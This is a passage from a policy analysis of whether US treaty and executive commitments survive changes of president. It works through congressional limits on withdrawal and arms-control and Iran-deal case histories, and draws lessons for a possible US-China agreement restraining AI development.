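Congress can also legislate on withdrawal after the country has joined an agreement. In 2019 Congress required the executive to notify it at least 120 days before giving the other parties notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allows its members to make unarmed reconnaissance flights over one another's territory. The Trump administration notified the other parties in May 2020 without observing the waiting period. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, defended this by arguing that the waiting period interfered with the president's "exclusive authority to execute treaties and to conduct diplomacy."

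Nevitt and Patel find support for the office's general position in the 2018 *Restatement*, an influential summary of American foreign relations law by the American Law Institute. But by their account, it recognises the president's power to leave an agreement only where Congress has not already limited that power. Congress had limited it for Open Skies, so the executive was claiming more power than the *Restatement* recognises, but the withdrawal still took effect.

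In December 2023 Congress went further to protect the North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of the NATO alliance. A provision in its annual defence law forbids the president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the treaty unless two thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act allowing it. The provision also denies him money to do so. Marco Rubio, who later became Trump's secretary of state, was one of its two main sponsors in the Senate.

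Under this law, a president who tried to leave NATO would be in a weaker legal position than the president who left Open Skies. In a well-known 1952 opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has forbidden it. He described a "zone of twilight" for cases where Congress has done neither, and Nevitt and Patel place most treaty exits there. The NATO law forbids exit outright, which also answers Powell's objection in *Goldwater*. Still, someone with standing would have to sue, and a court would have to be willing to decide the case. Nor does the law prevent a president from withdrawing troops or announcing that he will not defend an ally. It protects only membership, which matters to a rival only if it ensures that a country does what it agreed to do.

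The Constitution is equally vague about rejoining a treaty. Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the Senate's consent survives a withdrawal, so a later president can rejoin without a new vote. Nevitt and Patel agree that the consent survives unless Congress cancels it. In *US Will Stand Alone Outside World's Climate Treaty*, SEEC, a climate group in the House of Representatives, cites the climate lawyer DT Vollmer, who thinks rejoining could be extremely difficult without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Galbraith's argument would help most with multilateral treaties, which stay in force among the other members after the United States leaves. A treaty between only the United States and China would end if the United States left, so a later president would have to negotiate a new one.

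### The memorandum of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered his officials to withdraw the United States from 66 international bodies. His memorandum, which the Federal Register printed as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), resulted from a review of every treaty the United States belonged to and every intergovernmental organisation it funded as a member. The list includes the United Nations climate convention, the UN Population Fund, the International Law Commission and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, in which governments report their weapons transfers.

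The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), justified the order by saying that these bodies no longer served American interests and that many worked against the country's security, prosperity or sovereignty. A government elected to change policy has reason to stop paying for bodies that promote the old one, and the administration withdrew publicly, after a review. But it gave no separate reasons for each body, as Galbraith pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026), so outsiders could not tell which objections a reform might have met.

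Galbraith also showed that the number 66 is misleading, because most of the entries are neither treaties nor free-standing organisations. Some are informal groups, and many are offices within the United Nations, which the United States is not leaving. For the UN entities, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". The United States can skip their meetings and stop its voluntary payments, but it still owes the regular dues that help fund them. The memorandum was also only an instruction to officials, who had to give formal notice separately wherever a treaty required it.

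*The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support*, from the Center for Global Development, counts 160 international organisations that the United States funded in 2023. The country was leaving 22 of them, including the World Health Organization and UNESCO. Those 22 had received 4% of the money, or less than 1% without the two largest. The United States remained committed on paper to nearly all of about 200 multilateral treaties.

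The United States cut its payments to international organisations much more than its memberships. The administration's budget request for 2026 included about $1 billion in core funding for these organisations, compared with $4 billion in 2024. American funding commitments to the ten largest recipients other than NATO fell from about $11.1 billion in 2023 to $4.3 billion in 2025. Congress was preparing to restore part of the core funding. A rival that counted only formal exits would miss most of these cuts. Failing to pay money owed under a treaty is also open non-compliance.

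Officials have carried out the order gradually. The United States left the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, in January. In February it notified the United Nations that it was leaving the climate convention, which takes effect on 27 February 2027 according to the United Nations (2026). On 23 July 2026 it gave notice that it was leaving a treaty on tropical timber, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* lists 21 October as the end of its membership. Neither treaty exit had taken effect at the start of October.

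The memorandum also left the review open, and the United States has continued to withdraw from bodies not on the list. In late September it gave notice that it was leaving the Group of States against Corruption, which monitors anti-corruption standards in Europe and elsewhere. The State Department said membership brought no "tangible benefits to US national security". According to Gulf News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*, only Russia and Belarus had left the group before.

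In *Five Questions on America’s Withdrawal from International Organizations*, the political scientist Christina Cottiero (2026) distinguishes these exits from earlier American ones, such as the 1984 departure from UNESCO, when the United States still supported the wider system. She attributes the current withdrawals to a consistent hostility to international organisations. She argues that cuts to the State Department staff who would have to manage any return make the withdrawals worse. If she is right, Helfer's observation that exit can prompt a renegotiation applies less well to the withdrawals of 2026 than to those of the 1980s.

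### Party polarisation

A two-thirds vote nearly always requires support from both parties, which has become harder to get. John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser under George W. Bush, wrote in 2012 that the Senate had approved about 160 treaties during Bush's eight years but only nine in Barack Obama's first three. Obama sent the Senate fewer than 40 treaties in two terms, and Trump sent only a handful in his first. In *Dysfunctional Diplomacy*, Jeffrey Peake attributes much of the decline to polarisation. Presidents who expect obstruction turn to executive agreements and political commitments instead.

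The totals are a rough measure. Many Article II treaties concern routine matters such as extradition and double taxation, and one Republican senator, Rand Paul, held up the tax treaties for years over privacy concerns that few in his party shared. The Senate can still act quickly when both parties agree. In August 2022 it approved the admission of Finland and Sweden to NATO by 95 votes to 1.

Kenneth Schultz, in *Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017), argued that polarisation makes it harder to win bipartisan support for treaties or military action and to learn from failures, and makes sharp policy swings more likely when the presidency changes hands. Rachel Myrick extends the argument to democracies generally in *Polarization and International Politics* (2025). She thinks extreme partisanship weakens the advantages that scholars have credited to democracies, including stable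 policies and reliable commitments. Her work suggests a limit to the optimistic theories of Gaubatz and Lipson, which depend on institutions and public opinion keeping the policies of successive governments fairly similar.

Surveys show how much Democratic and Republican voters have disagreed about particular withdrawals. In *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*, Christopher Riehl reported a July 2020 survey on Open Skies and compared it with polls on three earlier withdrawals.

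| Agreement | Republicans who supported leaving | Democrats who opposed leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Paris climate agreement | 67% | 80% |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 51% | 84% |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 73% | 74% |
| Open Skies Treaty | 68% | 75% |

The 1,026 people in the Open Skies survey came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so they were not a random sample of Americans. Some read an argument for leaving, some an argument against, some both and some neither, and the figures are averages across the four groups. Few Americans are likely to have had firm views about reconnaissance flights before reading about them in the survey. The respondents had also learned that the United States intended to leave, and many may have sided with or against Trump. The polls therefore don't show that voters demanded these exits.

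The polling figures suggest that a president faces little political penalty among his own supporters for leaving an agreement of this kind. The Iran deal is a partial exception, since barely half of Republicans supported leaving it, but Trump left it too.

### Does Senate approval make a commitment last?

If Senate approval makes an agreement more durable, a rival might reasonably insist on an Article II treaty. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), Julian Nyarko found that Article II treaties lasted longer than executive agreements authorised by Congress, even after he allowed for differences such as subject and partner. He studied thousands of American agreements concluded from the 1980s onwards, using the State Department's published list of treaties in force to see when each one ended. His explanation is that a president who spends the time and political effort needed for a Senate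 vote shows that he takes the commitment seriously. The finding fits Lisa Martin's argument that involving the legislature makes promises more credible.

Presidents may choose the treaty route for commitments they already expect to last, so a Senate vote would not necessarily have saved any particular agreement. An agreement can also end by expiring or being replaced, which is very different from a new president repudiating it. Most of the agreements in such a sample are routine, and no political party campaigns against them, whereas a limit on AI between rivals would probably be prominent and contested.

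Jide Nzelibe (2018), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, argues by contrast that treaties approved with hardly any opposition are often the most fragile, because no interest group had to fight for them and none will fight to keep them. The drawbacks of such a treaty may be unclear at first, so few people resist it. When the drawbacks appear, the people it hurts organise against it, and nobody is ready to defend it. Trade agreements, however, passed narrowly after long battles between exporters and protected industries, and the exporters then had a strong interest in preserving them. Trading partners could also retaliate with tariffs of their own.

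His main examples are investment treaties and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and most of the withdrawals were by other countries, but there are similar American cases. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and the climate convention unanimously. Presidents later withdrew from the first two and have given notice of withdrawal from the third. These cases are not a representative sample, since many other treaties that passed just as easily remain in force, but they show that a large Senate majority at the start cannot prevent a president from leaving decades later.

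Nzelibe's favourite example of a durable agreement, the world trade system, also looks weaker now. He described it as remarkably resilient, but the Center for Global Development says both the Biden and second Trump administrations have widely flouted World Trade Organization rules. The United States has remained a member throughout, so the system has withstood the threat of exit better than that of open non-compliance.

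The two studies are compatible, because Nyarko compared Article II treaties with other kinds of agreement, while Nzelibe asked which political origins make an agreement easier to break. An American treaty on AI restraint would have one strength that Nzelibe found in trade agreements, since China could respond to an American exit by resuming development. But the treaty's benefits would be spread thinly across the public, while AI companies would bear much of the burden and have a strong reason to lobby for exit. On his argument, a president would be less likely to leave the treaty if doing so would hurt an organised group, perhaps the armed forces or firms whose business depended on the limits.

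## Case record: the ABM Treaty and later arms control exits

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The United States withdrew thirty years later, openly and with the required notice, after an election in which a president who wanted to amend the treaty was succeeded by one who wanted to leave it. The case is relevant to AI because the treaty restricted a technology that neither side had yet made to work well.

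### What the treaty limited, and why

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, reproduced by FAS, barred both countries from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States built one in North Dakota and shut it down in 1976. The treaty also banned developing or testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, so they could not help defend the interior.

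Limiting missile defences can discourage a nuclear first strike. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack would destroy nine tenths of the victim's. The victim could still retaliate with 100, enough to wreck the attacker's cities, so neither side attacks. If one country then built a defence that could stop 100 warheads, it would be nearly useless against a full attack, but it could stop the few that remained after its owner had struck first. The other country would therefore have reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis before it lost them. The Congressional Research Service report *National Missile Defense* describes this as the central Russian argument for keeping the treaty.

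The negotiators also hoped that limiting defences would slow the race in offensive weapons. At first it did not, and both countries added thousands of strategic warheads over the next fifteen years. NIPP (2021), an American think tank that favours missile defence, cites a senior Soviet military official who thought the treaty had let Moscow have considerably more offensive weapons than it otherwise would have. The treaty had spared the Soviet Union an expensive competition in a field where the Americans led, so Moscow could spend the money on missiles.

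The ABM Treaty had unlimited duration, but Article XV contained the usual exit clause for "extraordinary events" that jeopardised a party's supreme interests. A party had to give six months' notice before leaving and describe the events.

The Soviet Union committed the best-known violation of the treaty. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty. The Reagan administration stayed in the treaty, but in 1985 it announced a new interpretation that would let it test space-based defences most people had thought were banned. Congress resisted, and the Clinton administration formally gave up the new interpretation in 1993. The Soviet Union lied about its violation while the United States tried to loosen the treaty in public,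 which fits the common claim about how autocracies and democracies behave.

### The debate of the 1990s

American opponents wanted to leave the ABM Treaty long before they succeeded. In 1995 a study group at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, recommended that the United States overturn it. A speaker in the foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* recalled that people had thought the group mad for believing this was possible.

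The Clinton administration tried to update the treaty instead. In September 1997 it signed agreements with Russia and other former Soviet republics that settled which states had inherited the treaty and distinguished banned missile defences from permitted defences against shorter-range missiles. Congress insisted that Clinton send the succession agreement to the Senate as an amendment. He never did, partly because he feared that senators would reject it to kill the treaty itself.

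The threat was also changing. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld warned that a hostile state could build a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to, and weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. In 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for a missile defence system (recalled by Senator Chuck Hagel in U.S. Department of State, 2001). Clinton proposed 100 interceptors in Alaska, which could have stopped perhaps 20 missiles, and asked Russia to amend the treaty to allow them.

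Russia refused to modify the treaty. Its officials doubted that the United States would spend more than $100 billion to stop a handful of missiles, and they thought it could quickly add interceptors once it had the radars and satellites to guide them. Clinton also could not promise much in return. In April 2000 Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, vowed that any modified treaty from Clinton would be dead on arrival, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Helms Blasts Clinton on ABM Treaty*. That September, after two of three interception tests had failed, Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

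The Congressional Research Service thought that Russia had never believed Clinton would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, which may have made Russia less willing to bargain. By 2001 Russia seemed ready to relax the rules on testing, which might have satisfied Clinton, but George W. Bush wanted no limits at all. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, a foreign government has reason to offer a friendly incumbent good terms before an election. Russia did not offer Clinton such terms, though Senator Helms might have blocked a deal anyway.

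### The notice of December 2001

Bush gave formal notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. In its note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States said that states and other groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and that some had shown they were prepared to use them against the United States. It also said that a number of states were developing long-range missiles. Bush said that day that the attacks of 11 September had made the new dangers "all too clear".

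September 11 did not cause the decision, however. While running for president in 1999, Bush had promised to give prompt notice of withdrawal if Russia refused to amend the treaty, and in May 2001 he said that the United States had to leave the treaty's constraints behind. Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* reported that Rumsfeld admitted the administration had spent "the better part of the year" seeking a way for both countries to leave together. Putin said he had been ready to modify the treaty, but that the Americans would discuss only a joint exit. The attacks did make the exit easier to justify, and Russia's help afterwards reduced the difficulty of managing it.

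The concern about missiles was older and had support in both parties, so it was more than a pretext. It is less clear whether it met the treaty's test. Joe Biden, then a senator, doubted that the threats jeopardized the country's supreme interests. He and Senator Carl Levin pointed out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a long-range missile attack the least likely threat. But Biden conceded that the legal argument would probably not stop the president. Putin told the *Financial Times* that rogue states neither had strategic missiles nor were ever likely to get them, but North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile in 2017.

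The United States did not urgently need to leave the treaty to continue its missile defence research. Boese (2002), in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*, notes that the treaty would have allowed the new silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, if the Pentagon had built them strictly for testing. The head of the missile defence programme claimed that one benefit of leaving was the freedom to test a ship's radar against long-range missiles, but earlier Pentagon assessments had found the radar unsuitable for that task. The treaty would soon have become an obstacle, however, because in 2004 the Pentagon began putting interceptors into the Alaskan silos for use in a real attack.

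### How Russia responded

Before the exit, Russian officials had threatened to leave a range of arms control agreements and to put several warheads on each of their new missiles. Their first response was much milder. In a statement sent to the United Nations (Lavrov, 2001, *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*), Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said that it did not threaten Russia and that Russia could already overcome missile defences. In May 2002 he and Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012.

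This response, which defenders of the exit cite to show that the critics had been alarmist, is weaker evidence than it looks. Washington and Moscow had drafted their December statements together. Russia also had little money for a build-up and was making fewer than ten of its new intercontinental missiles a year. Igor Sergeyev, a former defence minister who advised Putin, said only that the exit would cause no problems for Russian security for 10 to 15 years. The Moscow Treaty was also a weak replacement, with no inspections of its own and a limit that applied only on the day the treaty was due to expire. Either party could leave on three months' notice without giving a reason.

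Critics point first to START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. These missiles are dangerous in a crisis because one can destroy several of the enemy's, which tempts each side to fire first. Russia declared on 14 June 2002, the day after the American exit, that START II no longer bound it. But the treaty had never entered into force. Russia ratified it only in 2000, on the condition that the United States approve the 1997 agreements, which Clinton had not dared to send to the Senate (Boese 2002, *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*). Many Russian politicians disliked the ban anyway, because replacing their multiple-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones would have been expensive. The American exit ended a treaty that had already stalled. Russian foreign ministry officials blamed Washington for both, according to Bellona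 (2002), a Norwegian environmental group that follows Russian nuclear affairs, while the defence minister denied that Russia was retaliating.

The other Russian response did not come until March 2018, when Putin presented several new weapons, including a glider that manoeuvres at hypersonic speed, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. He described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. The timing is close to Sergeyev's forecast, and all three weapons would help Russia get past missile defences, so the connection is plausible. But Soviet engineers had begun work on such a glider in the 1980s, in response to Reagan's missile defence programme, when the treaty was still in force. Putin was therefore partly relabelling an older project. He also had obvious reasons in 2018 to blame the United States for the cost.

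### China, which was not a party

China had no say in the treaty and no right to notice of withdrawal, but it perhaps had more to lose than Russia. In 2001 it had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, roughly the number that Clinton's "limited" system was supposed to stop. Russia, with thousands of warheads, could overwhelm such a system, but China might not be able to, particularly after an American first strike.

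China had objected to American missile defence more loudly than any country except Russia. When Washington gave notice, China's foreign ministry said only that its position was clear and asked the United States to consider the views of most countries. Two weeks earlier, the United Nations General Assembly had voted 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, to support the treaty. RFE/RL (2001) reported that Bush and Putin both spoke to the Chinese leader Jiang Zemin on the day of the announcement.

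China has since put more of its missiles on mobile launchers, fitted some with multiple warheads and built hundreds of new silos. Outside estimates put its stockpile at around 300 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2025. Missile defence could reasonably explain some of this, because a country that fears losing most of its missiles and having the rest intercepted needs more of them. But China was developing mobile missiles in the 1980s, and the fastest growth came almost two decades after the exit, when relations with the United States had worsened in many other ways. The exit probably contributed to the build-up, which had several causes, but nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much.

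### The INF Treaty: leaving a partner that cheats

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia secretly developed one. According to American intelligence officials, it first tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher, but over less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. The Obama administration publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then acknowledged it but claimed that its range was legal.

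The United States stayed in the treaty for nearly five more years and tried to bring Russia back into compliance. The Trump administration gave notice in February 2019 and withdrew in August. Both administrations agreed that Russia was cheating, so the change of president affected only the remedy. NATO endorsed the American finding.

The American withdrawal from the INF Treaty is the strongest case for a right to exit, since without one the United States would have remained bound by a limit that Russia ignored. But Trump also wanted to be free to match China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. A Chinese-American agreement on AI would face the same problem if a third country began to catch up.

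The exit did not make Russia give up the missile that had violated the treaty, and Russia could now deploy it openly. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of its own sixteen days after leaving. Russia offered not to deploy such missiles where the United States had not, but the two never agreed on how to check this, and NATO said that Russia had already deployed its missile. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine, and in August 2025 it declared its moratorium over, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. China refused to join a wider treaty and protested when the United States sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines in 2024.

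### Open Skies: a successor who did not return

When the Trump administration announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, its officials blamed repeated Russian violations, as Riehl recounts. Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad (its territory between Poland and Lithuania) and along part of its border with Georgia. Unlike the INF violation, these restrictions were obvious to everyone who tried to fly there.

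The exit took effect on 22 November 2020, nineteen days after Trump lost the election. Biden had condemned it as a candidate, but in May 2021 his administration told Russia that the United States would not rejoin, also citing Russian violations. By then Russia had begun its own withdrawal, which it completed that December. Perhaps Biden would have rejoined if Russia had behaved better. Still, a rival cannot count on the other party to reverse an American exit after winning the presidency. The United States has not rejoined any of the three treaties discussed so far, although Democrats have held the presidency for twelve years since it left the first.

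### New START: an agreement that ran out

New START, which Barack Obama signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Riehl had predicted that a Democratic president would extend it, and Biden did so within two weeks of taking office. But the treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years.

Russia was the first party to stop meeting its obligations under New START. It refused to resume inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, while promising to keep to the numerical limits. This was open non-compliance by an autocracy, and it left both sides without the means of checking those limits for the treaty's last three years.

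In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a deal. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian business newspaper Коммерсантъ, says the United States was unwilling to limit its arsenal while China was expanding, and would accept new agreements only if China took part. A Russian envoy quoted in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, instead blamed Washington's wish to be able to expand its arsenal quickly. The two explanations are compatible, because a country that wants to deter two large nuclear powers may want room to deploy more warheads.

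It is unclear whether any informal restraint followed. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months, but Коммерсантъ denied that there were even unspoken understandings. Any such deal would have expired in August, when Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington was refusing a dialogue under current conditions. On 19 October Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping if they met at a summit in China in November, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which relied on the Russian state broadcaster RT. The Kremlin also wants British and French weapons on the agenda, and each addition makes a deal harder to reach.

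### SALT II: restraint without ratification

Putin's offer had a precedent in SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979 to limit each side's long-range missiles and bombers. The treaty was already in trouble in the Senate when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Carter then asked senators to postpone their vote, and they never held it. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" during his campaign, so a Soviet official in 1981 might well have expected him to ignore it.

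Instead Reagan said in 1982 that he would not undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. When a new submarine was about to put the United States over one of the limits in 1985, he had an older one dismantled. The United States accused the Soviet Union of several violations, and the Soviet Union never made the overall cuts that ratification would have required, but both sides largely stayed within the other main ceilings. Reagan gave up the policy in May 1986, citing Soviet violations. That November the United States deployed one more bomber with cruise missiles, which put it over the ceiling on missiles and bombers with multiple weapons. By then the treaty would have expired even if the Senate had approved it.

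An unratified treaty therefore held back a hostile successor for more than five years, longer than some ratified agreements have survived a change of government. Bunn and Rhinelander (1997), two lawyers who had worked on arms control, proposed similar methods for use when the Senate and the Russian parliament were blocking treaties: matching unilateral steps, political commitments and executive agreements that need no vote. They did not think these could replace treaties. Reagan's policy worked partly because each side could count the other's silos and submarines from space and could respond to a breach by building more. Two governments observing an unratified limit on AI would need something as easy to count, possibly large data centres, though satellite photographs do not show what the owners are training there.

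## Case record: nuclear deals with Iran and North Korea

Donald Trump campaigned against the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, as Reagan had against SALT II, but unlike Reagan he abandoned the agreement once in office. He withdrew in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. George W. Bush also inherited a nuclear deal he disliked, the 1994 agreement with North Korea, but North Korea was already cheating in secret.

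### What each side gave in 2015

Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons normally use about 90%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or weapons, so other governments feared that Iran's civilian programme would let it build a bomb quickly. On 14 July 2015 Iran accepted limits on the programme in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), or JCPOA. The other participants were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

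Under the deal, for fifteen years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts its earlier stockpile at 10,000 kg. Iran would also cut its centrifuges from 19,000 to 6,104, according to the *Overview of the Iran Deal* from Senator Joe Manchin's office, and for ten years would use only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It would bring no uranium into Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, for fifteen years. The Obama administration estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months.

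Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could continuously monitor Iran's declared nuclear sites and ask to visit undeclared ones. A dispute over access could last at most 24 days.

Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and removed some 13,000 centrifuges. After the IAEA confirmed these steps in January 2016, the European Union ended its oil embargo and the United States suspended its "secondary" sanctions, which threaten foreign companies with losing access to American banks and customers if they do business with Iran. Much of the American relief depended on waivers that the president had to renew every few months, so a later president who opposed the deal could end that relief by not renewing them.

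The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal and contained the snapback procedure. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to continue the sanctions relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran. Iran had no comparable way to penalise the United States, only a paragraph recording its view that renewed sanctions would be grounds to stop performing its own commitments.

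### The senators' letter

On 9 March 2015, four months before the deal, 47 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders, organised by Tom Cotton, who was in his first months as a senator. They began by suggesting that the Iranians "may not fully understand our constitutional system" (*Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter*, on the website of Cotton's office). The senators said that they would regard any deal without congressional approval as a mere executive agreement. They wrote that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen" (JTA, *Nuclear agreement could end when Obama leaves office, 47 senators threaten*, 2015).

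Vice President Biden called the letter "beneath the dignity of an institution I revere" (PBS 2015, *GOP senators send open letter to Iran*). Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, replied that a president who revoked the agreement would commit "a blatant violation of international law" (Rome 2015, *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders*).

The senators were more accurate than Zarif about how firmly the deal would bind the next president. The State Department later told Congress that nobody had signed the JCPOA and that it contained only political commitments. Iran could argue that Resolution 2231 gave the deal legal force. But the Security Council had mostly used the words "endorsed" and "called upon" rather than "decided", and lawyers disagreed about how much that wording required.

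Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that he had not sought a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Under a law passed that May, Congress could block the deal by passing a resolution of disapproval over the president's veto. In September, 58 senators voted to advance the resolution, two short of the number needed to end debate. The deal therefore survived with the support of 42 senators, too few for a treaty, which would have needed 67. USIP's *Part I* lists seven Republicans who had declined to sign the letter, and all seven voted with their party in September.

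Obama chose the only form of agreement available to him, and Iran accepted it after a public warning that it might not last. Iran may have judged that any sanctions relief was worth having, or that no president would give up a deal that was working.

### The exit of May 2018

Trump stayed in the deal for more than a year and pressed the European participants to toughen it. On 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States was leaving. He objected that the main limits would expire, that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, and that Iran had lied about its past. A week before the announcement, Israel had displayed documents, taken from a warehouse in Tehran, about a weapons programme that Iran had run until 2003 and always denied.

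Trump did not show that Iran was exceeding the deal's nuclear limits. Iran had twice slightly exceeded its heavy water limit in 2016 and corrected it. The IAEA otherwise found Iran within the limits in every quarterly report, and Mint's *US-Iran peace deal* notes that the agency was still verifying compliance when the United States left the deal.

The administration gave companies 90 or 180 days to wind down their business but gave Iran no notice. The secondary sanctions worked even though every other participant opposed them. The French oil company Total had a contract to develop a huge Iranian gas field, but it left because American banks took part in more than 90% of the company's financing. The European Union forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions and later backed a special channel for trade with Iran, but the channel completed only one transaction. Iran's oil exports fell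 from about 2.5 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand within roughly a year.

Iran also invoked a binding treaty, its 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States, in a suit at the International Court of Justice. In October 2018 the court ordered Washington to stop obstructing trade in food, medicine and aircraft parts. The United States announced the same day that it would withdraw from that treaty too.

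### Iran's stepwise breaches

Iran kept to the nuclear limits for a year after the United States left the deal, while losing most of the sanctions relief it had bargained for. In May 2019 it announced that it would reduce its compliance in steps, which it would reverse if the relief returned.

| Date | Iran's step | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Passed the 300 kg limit and enriched to about 4.5% | The United States ended its last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil |
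| January 2020 | Dropped the limit on centrifuge numbers | An American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% | Assassins killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% | Saboteurs damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz |

Iran, an autocracy, broke the agreement openly and announced each breach in advance. It did so because it wanted to put pressure on the Europeans and Americans, which a secret breach could not have done. It became less open in February 2021, when it ended the inspectors' additional access.

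Enriching uranium to 60% takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium at that level by June 2025. By the agency's rule of thumb, about 42 kg is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten. The deal would have barred Iran from enriching above 3.67% until around the start of 2031.

The American exit does not explain every step Iran took. Iran blamed the sabotage and Fakhrizadeh's death on Israel, which had never been a party to the deal. Iran also began enriching uranium to 60% after American voters had replaced Trump with a president who wanted to return to the deal.

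### The demand for a guarantee

After taking office in January 2021, Joe Biden kept Trump's sanctions in place while his officials negotiated a joint return to the deal. Indirect talks began in Vienna that April. The Iranian negotiators demanded a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal again. The Americans answered that Biden had no legal power to bind his successors. That October, Biden joined the British, French and German leaders in a statement that the United States would stay in full compliance as long as Iran did, but he could promise this only for his own time in office.

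Republicans made sure Iran knew that a new deal might not last. In February 2022 Ted Cruz and 32 other senators wrote to Biden that the next administration would probably tear up any deal the Senate had not approved, perhaps as early as January 2025. Even Senate approval would not have given Iran the guarantee it wanted that the United States would not withdraw again. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002.

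Iran therefore looked for protection that did not depend on American law. It wanted to store its advanced centrifuges instead of destroying them, so that it could resume enrichment quickly if the United States left again. Negotiators also reportedly discussed a grace period in which foreign companies could keep doing business in Iran. The storage proposal responded to an imbalance in the 2015 deal, under which Iran had dismantled equipment while the United States had suspended penalties that it could restore in a day. An AI agreement would have the same imbalance if China shut down data centres in return for a suspension of American controls on chip exports.

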